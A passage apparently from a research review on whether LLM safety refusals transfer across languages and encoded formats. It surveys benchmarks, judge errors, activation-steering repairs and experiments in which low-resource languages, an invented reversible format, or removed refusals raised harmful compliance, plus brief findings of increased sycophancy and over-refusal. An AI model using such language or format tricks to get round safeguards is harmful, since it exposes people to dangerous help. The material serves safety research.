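Counting 22 configurations also makes the finding look broader than it is. The 16 Grok configurations are four models at four settings each, and the DeepSeek configurations are all one model, so the 22 come from only six or seven of the 16 models. Counting which language came last also gives a difference of half a point the same weight as Grok's difference of nearly ten. DeepSeek's unsafe rate was only about 3% across all languages, so its ranking of languages matters much less. By chance, each of the ten languages would come last for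 about 6 of the 61 configurations, but four settings of one model aren't independent tests.

Grok's result is large enough to stand despite these objections, and it is a problem for the idea that refusals always transfer worse than skills. Its rate of safe responses was 78.0% in English and 87.7% in Bengali, which is 112% of the English rate, while few people would expect its exam scores to be higher in Bengali than in English.

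Zhang and colleagues do not identify a mechanism for the reversal, but they suggest that developers may aim for different balances of helpfulness and safety. Training in helpfulness may also transfer imperfectly. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a model's response to a harmful request depends on the balance between the two. If Grok's developer worked hard to make it compliant in English, and that compliance carried over to Bengali less well than the refusals did, Grok would refuse harmful requests more often in Bengali. Without matched harmless requests, though, this would look the same as a greater reluctance to answer any request in Bengali.

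### Weaker refusals in African languages

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, found a more familiar pattern in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a language with about 2 million speakers. Faruna defines the loss of safety in a language as 1 minus the ratio of its refusal rate to the English rate, which gives losses of 39%, 44%, 56% and 61%. However, the published values are simple differences between the rates, so they run from 0.35 to 0.55.

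The benchmark has only 14 prompts per language, so each prompt changes the refusal rate by about 7 percentage points. The difference between Yoruba and Igala is roughly three prompts, too few to rank the four languages. The English prompts ask for harmful help directly, while the others place the request in a culturally familiar setting, such as a royal court or a collection of folklore. The comparison therefore varies both language and framing. Faruna argues that language was the main factor, but the published rates can't separate their effects.

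The method of counting refusals probably exaggerates the gap as well. A program looks for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it can count a long, clear refusal in Yoruba as compliance. It also treats any answer of fewer than 20 words as a likely refusal, so it can count a short, compliant answer as a refusal.

The general direction is still credible because stronger studies also show it. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports fewer refusals of unsafe prompts in ten African languages than in English translations of the same prompts. The size of the gap depended on the evaluator. The project's own evaluator detected more refusals in the African languages than a baseline evaluator did, possibly because it could process longer answers without cutting them off.

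*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reviews 50 studies, selected from about 1,500 search results, and concludes that safety is consistently weaker in low-resource languages. The review adds less to Faruna's result than 50 new studies would, because it includes Faruna's benchmark and the early studies from 2023 and 2024. It also doesn't combine the results into an average effect, so it can't show how large the gap usually is or how often it reverses.

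The item-response study contradicts this less than its headline finding suggests. In 39 of its 61 configurations, the least safe language was not English. On MultiJail, none of the Gemini or GPT configurations was least safe in English, and GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Igala is also a harder test than Bengali, which has a much larger presence on the web. Refusals usually seem to be weaker in low-resource languages, though the exceptions depend heavily on the model.

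### Errors in translation and judging

A bad translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. In MultiJail, Zhang and colleagues found "hot-wire a car" translated as "warm a car". Although people had translated the set by hand, native speakers who rated 945 prompt pairs in Chinese, Thai and Bengali found 40 with poor or unintelligible translations and another 66 with noticeable problems, about 11% in total.

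Translation errors explain some extreme results but not the overall pattern. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in prompt-specific gaps. The average gap was 0.58 for badly translated prompts and 0.13 for well-translated ones, but most of the prompts had good translations. A researcher studying why a particular prompt fails in Thai should check its translation first, but translation errors probably don't explain a 40-point fall in refusals.

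Judging the answers can introduce larger errors. In the institutes' test, the automated judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese. The Japanese figure is larger than the safety gap between English and any other language in that test. Vij and colleagues avoided this problem by using the human judgments for their main results. Their automated judge often accepted answers in several languages that began with a warning and then gave harmful information.

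GPT-5.2, the judge in the item-response study, did better, agreeing with two human evaluators on 93.2% and 96.6% of a sample of 300 answers. For languages other than English, Chinese, Thai and Bengali, those checks relied on Google Translate. Disagreement of 3 to 7% is small compared with Grok's ten-point difference between English and Bengali, but it is about as large as the total unsafe rate of the Claude and DeepSeek models. Small differences between languages in those families are therefore weak evidence that safety varies by language.

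Refusals vary between cultures. The institutes' annotators noticed that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid blunt rejections, which would seem impolite. In Cantonese, a model sometimes just described a legal alternative. A program that searches for direct refusals will miss these answers. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares refusals in English and Somali and has a native speaker check some of the automated judge's labels, which can catch this kind of mistake.

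### Incoherent answers and local harms

The institutes also got unusable answers like those Nawal and colleagues found in small models. One model answered a Telugu question about someone's parents with nonsense about a film star, switching between Telugu and English. The annotators added a "not applicable" label for such answers, because neither "safe" nor "unsafe" described them. The problem was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. It seems much less serious in stronger models, given that Zhang and colleagues found a 2.2% incomprehension rate for Grok.

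Zhang and colleagues looked for cultural differences that remain after good translation by asking native speakers to examine 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme language gaps. They identified a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some prompts mentioned American racial slurs or institutions such as the FBI, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. Because the sample is small and deliberately extreme, it can't be used to estimate how often culture affects ordinary prompts.

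Local law can matter as much as local norms. One of the institutes' prompts was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotators judged Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had already expired, so a model that helped would do nothing wrong.

Some of MultiJail's supposedly harmful prompts are harmless in any country. GPT-5.2 classified 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to prevent criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing that question counts as safe, although it is over-refusal. A model could therefore get a better safety score in Bengali by refusing more legitimate questions.

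### Prompts that models may have seen before

Many multilingual safety tests are translations of English prompts that have been public for years. Developers may have trained models to refuse those prompts or close variants. If so, the English refusal rate partly measures familiarity with the test, and the drop in other languages makes refusals seem to transfer worse than they do. The same problem can affect knowledge tests, because a model that has memorized some of the English questions will appear to lose more skill in other languages than it does.

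In *AfriGuard*, the English prompts are translations of the African-language ones, so familiarity is a less likely explanation for the higher refusal rate in English. Familiarity can't explain Grok's results, since familiar prompts should make a model look safer in English.

Grok's reversal may have occurred simply because prompts written by English speakers work better as attacks in English. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the reversal also appeared on XSafety, whose prompts were translated with Google Translate. But machine translation can make a request less clear or less threatening. A better test would use new prompts written by native speakers of each language and matched for the harm they request.

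### Poor transfer or missing training data

Observing models in use can show which models have a gap and how large it is. It can also refute claims that something always happens, as Grok's results do. But researchers need to know what training a model received in the target language before they can interpret a gap as a failure of transfer.

An outside tester can't tell from refusal rates alone how well safety training transfers between languages. Suppose two developers each release a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests in English and 45% in Yoruba. One developer used no Yoruba in safety fine-tuning, so half of the English refusal rate carried over without direct training, which suggests substantial transfer. The other used thousands of Yoruba safety examples and still reached only 45%, which suggests that refusals are hard to teach in Yoruba even with direct training.

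High safety scores are just as ambiguous, because a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests in Swahili may have generalized its refusals from English or learned them from thorough safety training in Swahili.

Comparing many languages doesn't separate the possible causes, because they tend to occur together. A language with little text on the web usually has little pretraining data and few safety examples, and its translations and automated judges are often worse. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* identifies pretraining coverage as the main bottleneck in several of the studies it reviews, but refusals would also correlate with the amount of web text if the real cause were a shortage of safety examples.

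*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) distinguishes two ways that a language's coverage in training data could affect safety. A model might fail to recognize harm because it saw little pretraining text in that language, or it might recognize the harm but fail to act on it because its safety training lacked examples in that language. Telling these apart requires training records broken down by language and controlled comparisons that change one kind of coverage at a time.

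Item response theory can't replace those records. It estimates language difficulty only from whether responses were safe, so it doesn't directly measure comprehension. Javanese could get a high difficulty estimate because models understand it poorly or because every developer neglected it in safety training. Adding the same amount to γ and to every model's δ for Javanese also leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. How much of a shared failure is attributed to the language rather than the models therefore depends on the statistical assumptions, not the responses.

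Developers could make these measurements much more informative by publishing how many safety examples they used in each language. Researchers could then compare languages with similar pretraining but different safety coverage. Without that information, they have to train models themselves and leave some languages out of the safety training.

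## What happens inside a model when refusal fails in another language

When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba, it may have missed the harm, or it may have recognized the harm and failed to refuse. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from refusal rates alone, but with open models they can also examine the calculations that lead to a reply. The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment fits the second case better, because in the first the model's ability to recognize harm has also failed to carry over to Yoruba.

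### Reading a direction and changing it

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text. To find a *harmfulness direction*, researchers give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the activations at one layer at the end of each request. They average the activations for each set and subtract:

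v = (harmful average − harmless average) / length of the difference

A request with activations h then gets the harmfulness score s = h · v.

Suppose there were only two activations, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (2, −2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 4.6 and the harmless average scores −0.4. A new request with activations (4, 1) scores 3.2, which is closer to the harmful average.

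If these scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones in Yoruba, the model's activations contain information about harm in Yoruba. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because activations also contain many details of a text that don't affect whether the model refuses.

To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers change the activations along it while the model replies. If suppressing the direction makes refusals rarer, the refusals depended on it. If strengthening it produces a refusal, the direction can trigger one. But that doesn't show the model had recognized the request as harmful, because strengthening the direction enough can also make a model refuse a harmless request.

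Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a direction that predicts refusals but doesn't reliably cause them. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the major Indian languages, using harmful requests that were each closely matched with a harmless version. They computed a harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless requests, and a refusal direction from replies that refused and replies that complied. Strengthening the refusal direction produced a refusal in at most one in five attempts. Strengthening the harmfulness direction at every step of the reply produced refusals for 65% of the harmful requests that the model had previously answered, and for only 4% of the harmless ones. A random change of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time.

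The harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages were almost parallel in the middle layers, with a cosine of 0.90 (1 would mean identical directions). In most layers, Sarvam-30B sends each piece of text through a few of 128 specialized subnetworks. The subnetworks most associated with harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but by the last layer the overlap was no greater than chance. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this divergence could be why refusal fails in one language and not another, though they studied only one model in depth.

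### A harm signal that survives in low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues tested whether this pattern holds across more languages in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages, machine-translated from English. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones, but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones.

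Some individual results were much worse. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its behavior showed no sign that it could tell the two apart.

The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages alone and used it to score requests in the other languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The weakest low-resource results were still far above the 50% expected by chance. Suppressing the direction sharply reduced refusals in the high-resource languages, so the models rely on it to refuse requests in those languages.

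Harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages, so many may have scored too low to trigger a refusal. When the researchers strengthened the direction in Qwen, many refusals returned, and the lower-resource languages needed a larger increase.

These results support Millidge's argument that judging is easier than doing. On Global-MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, the same three models scored between 23% and 35% in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. Information about harm remained readable in languages where the models could barely answer exam questions. Because their exam skill was so low, the models are also poor examples of skill outlasting safety. However, the test format may have lowered the scores. The researchers ran the exam only in these four languages, to check that their repair did no damage, so there are no English scores for comparison.

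The harmfulness score may also partly measure topic. The harmful requests came from collections built to test safety and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so the two groups differ in topic and wording as well as harm. Kompella and Mahajan's matched requests control for this better.

### Recalibration with a few examples

Aziz and colleagues used the surviving signal to strengthen refusals without retraining the models:

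1. They computed a harmfulness direction for each high-resource language and combined these into ten scores per request.
2. They trained a simple classifier on the scores, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests from each high-resource language.
3. They added 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language and recalibrated the classifier's threshold.
4. As the model replied, they pushed its activations toward refusal if the classifier had labeled the request harmful, and toward an ordinary answer if it had not.

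In the low-resource languages, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 points to 54.5. The better of two competing methods reached 33.6 with the same data. The table gives each model's average refusal rates, and the last column shows how much of the original fall in refusals of harmful requests the repair reversed.

| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource: before → after | Harmless refused, low-resource: before → after | Share of fall reversed |
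|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% | 30% |

The target-language examples mattered most for Llama. The gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts fell from 26.6 points to 19.0 with a classifier calibrated only on high-resource languages, but rose to 41.5 with the target-language examples added.

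The repair failed for different reasons in different models. Of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered, the classifier had mislabeled 94% as harmless. In 68% of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier had correctly identified the harm and the researchers had pushed the model toward refusal, but Qwen answered anyway. Llama's failures were split about evenly between these two causes. In Amharic, the classifier identified 84% of the harmful requests to Qwen, but Qwen still answered more than half of all harmful requests after the push. Better calibration of the classifier would therefore fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but not most of Qwen's.

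The repair also worked on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and related languages. The refusal rate rose from 6% to 68% in Qwen, from 15% to 89% in Gemma and from 16% to 60% in Llama. Those figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the models also refused more harmless ones.

The exact refusal rates are less certain than the differences between the models' internal scores. The automated judge disagreed with human annotators on 45 of 600 replies, and in 32 of those cases it had counted an answer as a refusal. Another group tested Gemma on the same 572 harmful prompts in Yoruba, but translated the replies into English and used a different judge. They found that Gemma refused 43%, compared with 67% in the tests by Aziz and colleagues. The evidence that harm remains readable doesn't depend on either judge, because it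 uses the requests' labels rather than the models' replies.

### Evidence of a weaker or missing signal

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who reported the lower Yoruba figure, found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that refusal directions computed in different languages were roughly parallel, and that an English direction affected refusals in all the other languages they tested. They still attributed the safety gap to models being worse at recognizing harmful requests outside English, because the internal representations of harmful and harmless requests overlapped more in those languages. According to Aziz and colleagues, Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) take a similar view in *The Hidden Space of Safety*.

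*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, presented at ICML 2026, gives more evidence for this explanation. It reports that harmful requests are less separated from harmless ones in low-resource languages than in English, and that the difference correlates strongly with how often attacks succeed. Its experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the models Aziz and colleagues tested.

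*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* extends the tests to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the larger Qwen2.5-14B. It measures separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when the two groups of requests are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. Strengthening the English direction cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen answered in Belarusian from 24% to 1%, but the share was still 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

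The weakest signal appears in Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in several models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Their measure takes the average difference between harmful and harmless activations in each language and calculates how much of the English difference it retains:

retained share = (English difference · target difference) / (English difference · English difference)

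A value of 100% would mean that harmful and harmless requests in another language are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. At 0%, their average scores would be equal. For literal translations, Swahili retained 27% in Llama, while the other 11 combinations of model and language in the main results ranged from −7% to 9%.

Native speakers also rewrote the harmful requests to fit local contexts. This barely changed the average differences, so unfamiliar cultural references probably don't explain why the retained shares were so low.

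### Whether the studies conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers are asking different questions. Harmful and harmless requests can be less separated in Yoruba than in English but still far enough apart for a classifier to distinguish them. In the invented threshold example, the shift in scores, not the weaker separation, caused most of the added error. A correlation between weak separation and successful attacks therefore doesn't establish that weak separation is the main cause.

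The silhouette score can also be close to 0 when requests are easy to separate along one direction. Suppose a model has 1,000 activations, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the average harmful request differs from the average harmless one by 4 along a single direction. A score along that direction would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.8% of the time. But the typical distance between two requests would be √2000, or 44.7, within a group and √2016, or 44.9, between groups. The silhouette score would be only about 0.004, because almost all of the distance would come from the other 999 dimensions, where the groups don't differ.

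A test at a single layer can also miss a signal that appears at other layers. In Qwen2.5-14B, Bashkir's direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, the layer tested, but aligned better with it around layers 35 to 40. Tajik's aligned best earlier, around layers 20 to 25.

These explanations don't fully reconcile the findings of Oppong and colleagues with those of Aziz and colleagues. Both groups tested Amharic and Swahili in small Qwen2.5 models. The retained shares of about −1% imply that harmful and harmless requests had nearly equal average scores, in which case the scores would usually rank them little better than chance. Yet Aziz and colleagues found rankings well above chance. The groups used different prompts and layers, and one computed its direction from English alone while the other combined ten languages. Finding out which difference matters would require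 running both measures on the same prompts at several layers.

Oppong and colleagues also interpret their results as a failure to act. They describe a fluent Swahili reply in which Mistral complied with a harmful request, and conclude that the model understood the request but didn't connect it to refusal. The reply shows that Mistral understood what the user wanted, but not that it recognized the harm. The retained shares can't settle this, because the researchers didn't change the activations and observe the effect. In Amharic, the models also split words into many small fragments, which may have distorted the measurements.

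The amount of skill a model has in a language may explain much of the remaining variation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, found that middle layers group requests mainly by meaning, while early and late layers group them mainly by language. They trained a small classifier on middle-layer activations in English, Chinese and Korean, and then used it to recognize harmful requests in Swahili. Across the Qwen2.5 family, its accuracy depended closely on each model's Swahili exam score:

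harm recognition = c · (1 − a · e^(−b · exam accuracy))

The constants a, b and c are fitted to the data. Recognition rises quickly as a weak model improves, then levels off. The curve fits very closely, but this is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because the formula has three adjustable constants and the models come from a single family. Yang and colleagues saw similar patterns in Qwen3 and in other languages. If the relationship holds generally, a weak model may fail to refuse because it can't recognize the harm, while a stronger one fails mostly because it doesn't act on what it recognizes.

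### The training stage at which the gap appears

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap through training. In their ICML slides, Lucas and colleagues describe modest differences between languages in the base model, a reward model that performs near chance in low-resource languages, and a gap that "widens sharply" in the aligned model.

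Most of the underlying numbers come from *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which tested versions of LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from 2023. Its harmful rate is the share of relevant replies that were harmful, so it excludes nonsense and replies that didn't address the request.

| Version of LLaMA-2 7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
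| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| Fine-tuned on safe answers in all the languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Meta's released chat model | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages appears during alignment training, but alignment training may not be the underlying cause. The base model had hardly learned to refuse in any language, so its safety could not drop much from one language to another. Only 33% of its replies in high-resource languages and 25% in low-resource ones were relevant to the request.

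The second row is more informative because the researchers translated the safety examples into all the test languages. The gap still grew to 13 points, so missing safety examples can't be the whole explanation. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to the small amount of pretraining text in low-resource languages. Poor machine translations could also have contributed by making the safety examples less useful in those languages.

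The reward-model results fit the pretraining explanation. Lucas and colleagues report that multilingual reward models chose the better of two answers 63–66% of the time in high-resource languages and 49–50% of the time in low-resource ones, which is about chance. A reward model that performs at chance gives reinforcement learning no useful signal. Accuracy was also poor in high-resource languages, which may be why reinforcement learning increased the rate of harmful responses even there. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that these results need replication in more languages.

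The newer models that Aziz and colleagues tested seem to avoid part of this problem, since they carry a readable harm signal in low-resource languages. But telling a harmful request from a harmless one may be easier than choosing the better of two answers, so a model that does the first well could still be a poor reward model.

Lucas and colleagues also tried to isolate the cause by using 50 dialects of English, which avoids translation problems. Safety classifiers averaged 82.8% accuracy in Standard American English and 67.1% across the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples reduced the average gap to 0.2 points or less, but the classifiers still missed harmful content about 6 points more often in six dialects. They treat this remaining gap as evidence that alignment can't make up for pretraining, but the much larger improvement suggests that it usually can when the model already knows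 the language well.

### What each diagnosis implies for transfer

A developer can correct a shifted threshold with a few dozen labeled requests in the target language, or sometimes with examples from another language. When Aziz and colleagues calibrated Gemma's classifier on one low-resource language, it performed almost as well on the others. Llama's accuracy dropped substantially in the same test. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* proposes another repair that requires no further training, in which a small calculated change to the weights transfers safety behavior from high-resource languages to low-resource ones.

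If the model can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, changing the refusal threshold won't help, because a lower threshold would catch more harmful requests only by refusing more harmless ones. The model has to learn the distinction, either from more text in the language or from training designed to teach it. This can sometimes happen after pretraining. For example, *MPO* (2025) describes a training method that made the difference between safe and unsafe answers clearer in a model's Swahili activations.

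When Qwen failed in Amharic, the harm was still readable inside the model, but pushing the model toward refusal often had no effect. These failures need a different fix, training that connects recognizing harm to refusing. Yang and colleagues tried this by giving Qwen2.5-7B the output of their harm classifier while training it to respond safely in English, Chinese and Korean. Attacks in Swahili, which the training left out, succeeded 13% of the time, compared with about 50% after ordinary safety training in the same three languages.

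Before collecting safety data in a new language, a developer can check whether the model's activations already separate harmful requests from harmless ones in that language. If they do, the developer can then test whether strengthening this signal restores refusals without making the model refuse more harmless requests. If they don't, the model may need to learn more of the language before it can learn what to refuse in it.

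## Experiments on carrying safety training into a new language or format

If the coverage argument is right, a safety gap between languages will close once developers add safety examples in the weaker language. To test this, researchers need to control what a model learns in each language, which is hard with natural languages because pretraining data already includes them in different and mostly unpublished amounts. An invented way of writing avoids this problem because no model has been trained on either skills or refusals in it.

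### Ability and safety in an unfamiliar format

In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) rewrote English text using a simple, reversible rule that preserves its meaning. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, couldn't use the new format at first, scoring 0% on all three exams and giving no harmful answers.

The researchers then taught models the format by fine-tuning them or by putting examples in the prompt. They gave each model the same questions and harmful requests both in ordinary English and in the new format. The table shows the results for the fine-tuned models, with ordinary English first in each cell. Each figure is an average of three runs on 100 prompts.

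| Model | Science exam | Arithmetic problems | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.0% → 90.0% | 83.0% → 88.0% | 13.3% → 74.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 57.3% → 72.3% | 63.3% → 64.3% | 3.7% → 67.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.7% → 65.0% | 54.7% → 55.3% | 18.7% → 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0% → 68.3% | 75.0% → 4.7% | 3.7% → 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.0% → 68.7% | 52.7% → 54.0% | 80.3% → 78.0% |

GPT-4.1 mini kept most of its ability, although its score on MMLU, a broader knowledge exam, fell from 62.7% to 53.0%. Qwen lost almost all of its ability to do arithmetic, so its skills did not reliably carry over. Mistral already answered most harmful requests in ordinary English, so its refusal rate could not fall much further.

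Two commercial models learned the format only from examples in the prompt, so their weights did not change. Harmful compliance rose from 2.3% to 43.0% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 0% to 12.0% in Claude 4 Sonnet. Gemini lost at most 7.3 points on any of the three exams.

Most harmful requests ask for a long, open-ended answer, unlike exam questions. Li and colleagues therefore wrote a harmless twin for each harmful request. For example, they paired a request for an article on trafficking endangered species with a request for one on protecting them. GPT-4.1 mini fulfilled 99.0% of the twins in ordinary English and 98.3% in the new format, while Llama3-8B fulfilled 91.7% and 87.3%. The models could still follow this kind of request in the new format, so harmful compliance rose because they refused less often.

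Other trained behavior also weakened. On questions that gave no evidence for choosing between two social groups, Gemini chose the stereotyped answer 2.0% of the time in ordinary English and 15.7% in the new format. It also sided with the user's stated opinion over the reference answer 52.0% of the time in ordinary English and 68.7% in the new format.

### Training without harmful examples

These results overstate how poorly safety training transfers, because some of the examples used to teach the format were harmful. When Li and colleagues raised the share of harmful examples in Llama3-8B's training from 5% to 20%, its rate of complying with harmful requests in the new format rose from 61.3% to 79.7%.

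A cleaner test is to teach the model the new format using only harmless examples. After this, Llama3-8B complied with 1.7% of harmful requests in ordinary English and 40.3% in the new format, while its exam scores in the two formats stayed within 3 points of each other. Safety therefore failed to carry over even without harmful examples in the new format.

Even the 40.3% understates how much refusal was lost. In one run the researchers examined closely, Llama complied with 41% of the harmful requests, refused 10% and gave unclear answers to the other 49%.

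With only harmless examples in the prompt, compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 11% in Gemini and from 0% to 28% in Claude. Claude's rate was lower, at 12%, when the prompt also contained harmful examples. Perhaps those examples made Claude more likely to refuse, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The size of the effect also depends on the type of conversation. In a test where the harmful request developed over three turns, Llama's failure rate was 12.7% in ordinary English and 15.3% in the new format. Newer products may block the format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty refusals to the researchers' prompts, probably because Anthropic had changed its filtering.

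### Refusal examples in the old format and the new one

In the most informative experiment, Li and colleagues added refusal examples to the harmless training data. They trained one copy of Llama3-8B on refusals in ordinary English and another on the same refusals in the new format.

| Refusal examples added | Harmful compliance, ordinary English | Harmful compliance, new format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 40.3% |
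| In ordinary English | 1.7% | 38.3% |
| In the new format | 1.0% | 8.3% |

Training on refusals in the new format shrank the gap between the formats from 38.6 points to 7.3, while training on refusals in ordinary English barely helped. Exam scores hardly changed.

The coverage argument predicts this failure. Training on harmless requests gave the model practice at answering in the new format but none at refusing. It may even have taught the model always to answer in this format, since every example showed a helpful answer. On this reading, the model was following its training in the new format, and we can learn little about alignment in particular from the failure.

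Unequal supervision doesn't fully explain the difference. Much of the knowledge that Llama needed for the exams came from pretraining on ordinary text, and the model could use it in the new format once it had learned that format. Llama had also learned to refuse harmful requests in ordinary text, but it mostly did not refuse them in the new format. Its existing knowledge therefore needed less new supervision to carry over than its existing refusals did.

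The failure of training on ordinary-English refusals to carry over to the new format is weaker evidence of poor transfer than it appears. Llama already refused nearly all harmful requests in ordinary English, so this training had few errors to correct and probably changed the model very little. It might transfer better in a model that was still learning to refuse.

Measurements inside Llama suggest that it could still refuse requests in the new format, but that refusal was harder to trigger. In the later-middle layers, a classifier trained on the model's activations for ordinary text ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about 99% of the time for ordinary text and about 80% of the time for the new format. When the researchers replaced some of the activations for a harmful request with those from its ordinary-English version, harmful compliance fell from 52% to 2%.

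Having the model write out each request in ordinary English before answering also cut harmful compliance from 40.3% to 14.3%. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model may recognize a harmful request in a language it handles poorly if it translates the request first.

A better test of whether alignment transfers worse than skill would teach the model the new format through translation exercises alone, so that it practiced neither answering nor refusing requests in that format. If the model could then answer exam questions but still failed to refuse harmful requests, a habit of always answering could not explain the failure. Such a habit could still explain Li and colleagues' results, but they do show that a model can become useful in a new domain well before its refusals work there.

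### English, several languages or the target language

Tests in natural languages are less controlled but more practical. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) began with versions of Llama 3.1 whose weights other developers had edited to remove refusals. They restored refusals with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. Each training pair contained a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request.

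The dataset covers 12 European languages, with 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test requests in each. The researchers call English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian low-resource. Even these low-resource languages have far more web text than Yoruba or Igbo. The table gives average harmful compliance for each group.

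| Training languages | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

English safety training carried over surprisingly well. In the larger model, it eliminated most harmful compliance in languages that the safety examples didn't include, although the rate was still 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Adding the target languages to the safety training cut the remaining gap between the two groups from 7.9 points to 0.6, which supports the coverage argument.

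The smaller model, by contrast, complied with harmful requests in the low-resource languages less often after English-only training than after training on all 12 languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training alone is insufficient, but these rates don't support that conclusion for the smaller model.

English-only training did have another drawback in the smaller model. The share of answers in the user's own language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language is still safe, but less useful to someone who can't read it. The larger model nearly always answered in the right language.

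These experiments may also overstate how well safety training in English transfers to other languages. Llama had already learned to refuse in several languages before other developers removed that behavior. Some connections between languages may have survived, so the English examples could have reactivated refusals in other languages that a new model would have to learn from scratch.

The effect on ability was small, with average scores on a multilingual knowledge exam falling by at most about 0.3 points. Over-refusal is a bigger concern, because every preferred answer in the training data was a refusal and the main tests don't measure how often the models refused harmless requests.

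Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, fine-tuned small Qwen3, Llama3.2 and Gemma3 models on safety examples in English alone or in both English and Italian. Although Italian is a high-resource language, English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian, and it made some models worse. Training in both languages repeatedly did worse than other methods, while changing the prompt generally worked.

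By contrast, English-only training of Krasnodębska and colleagues' smaller model cut harmful compliance in Italian from 64.3% to 2.9%. The training method may explain part of the difference. Wu and Brandao used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good answers, while Krasnodębska and colleagues used DPO, which also trains it away from bad ones. The models and their earlier training differed too, so we can't isolate the cause by comparing the two studies.

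### Using English safeguards to teach other languages

Good safety examples are expensive to produce in many languages, and translations can be poor. Several newer methods therefore use the model's behavior in English to guide its safety training in other languages.

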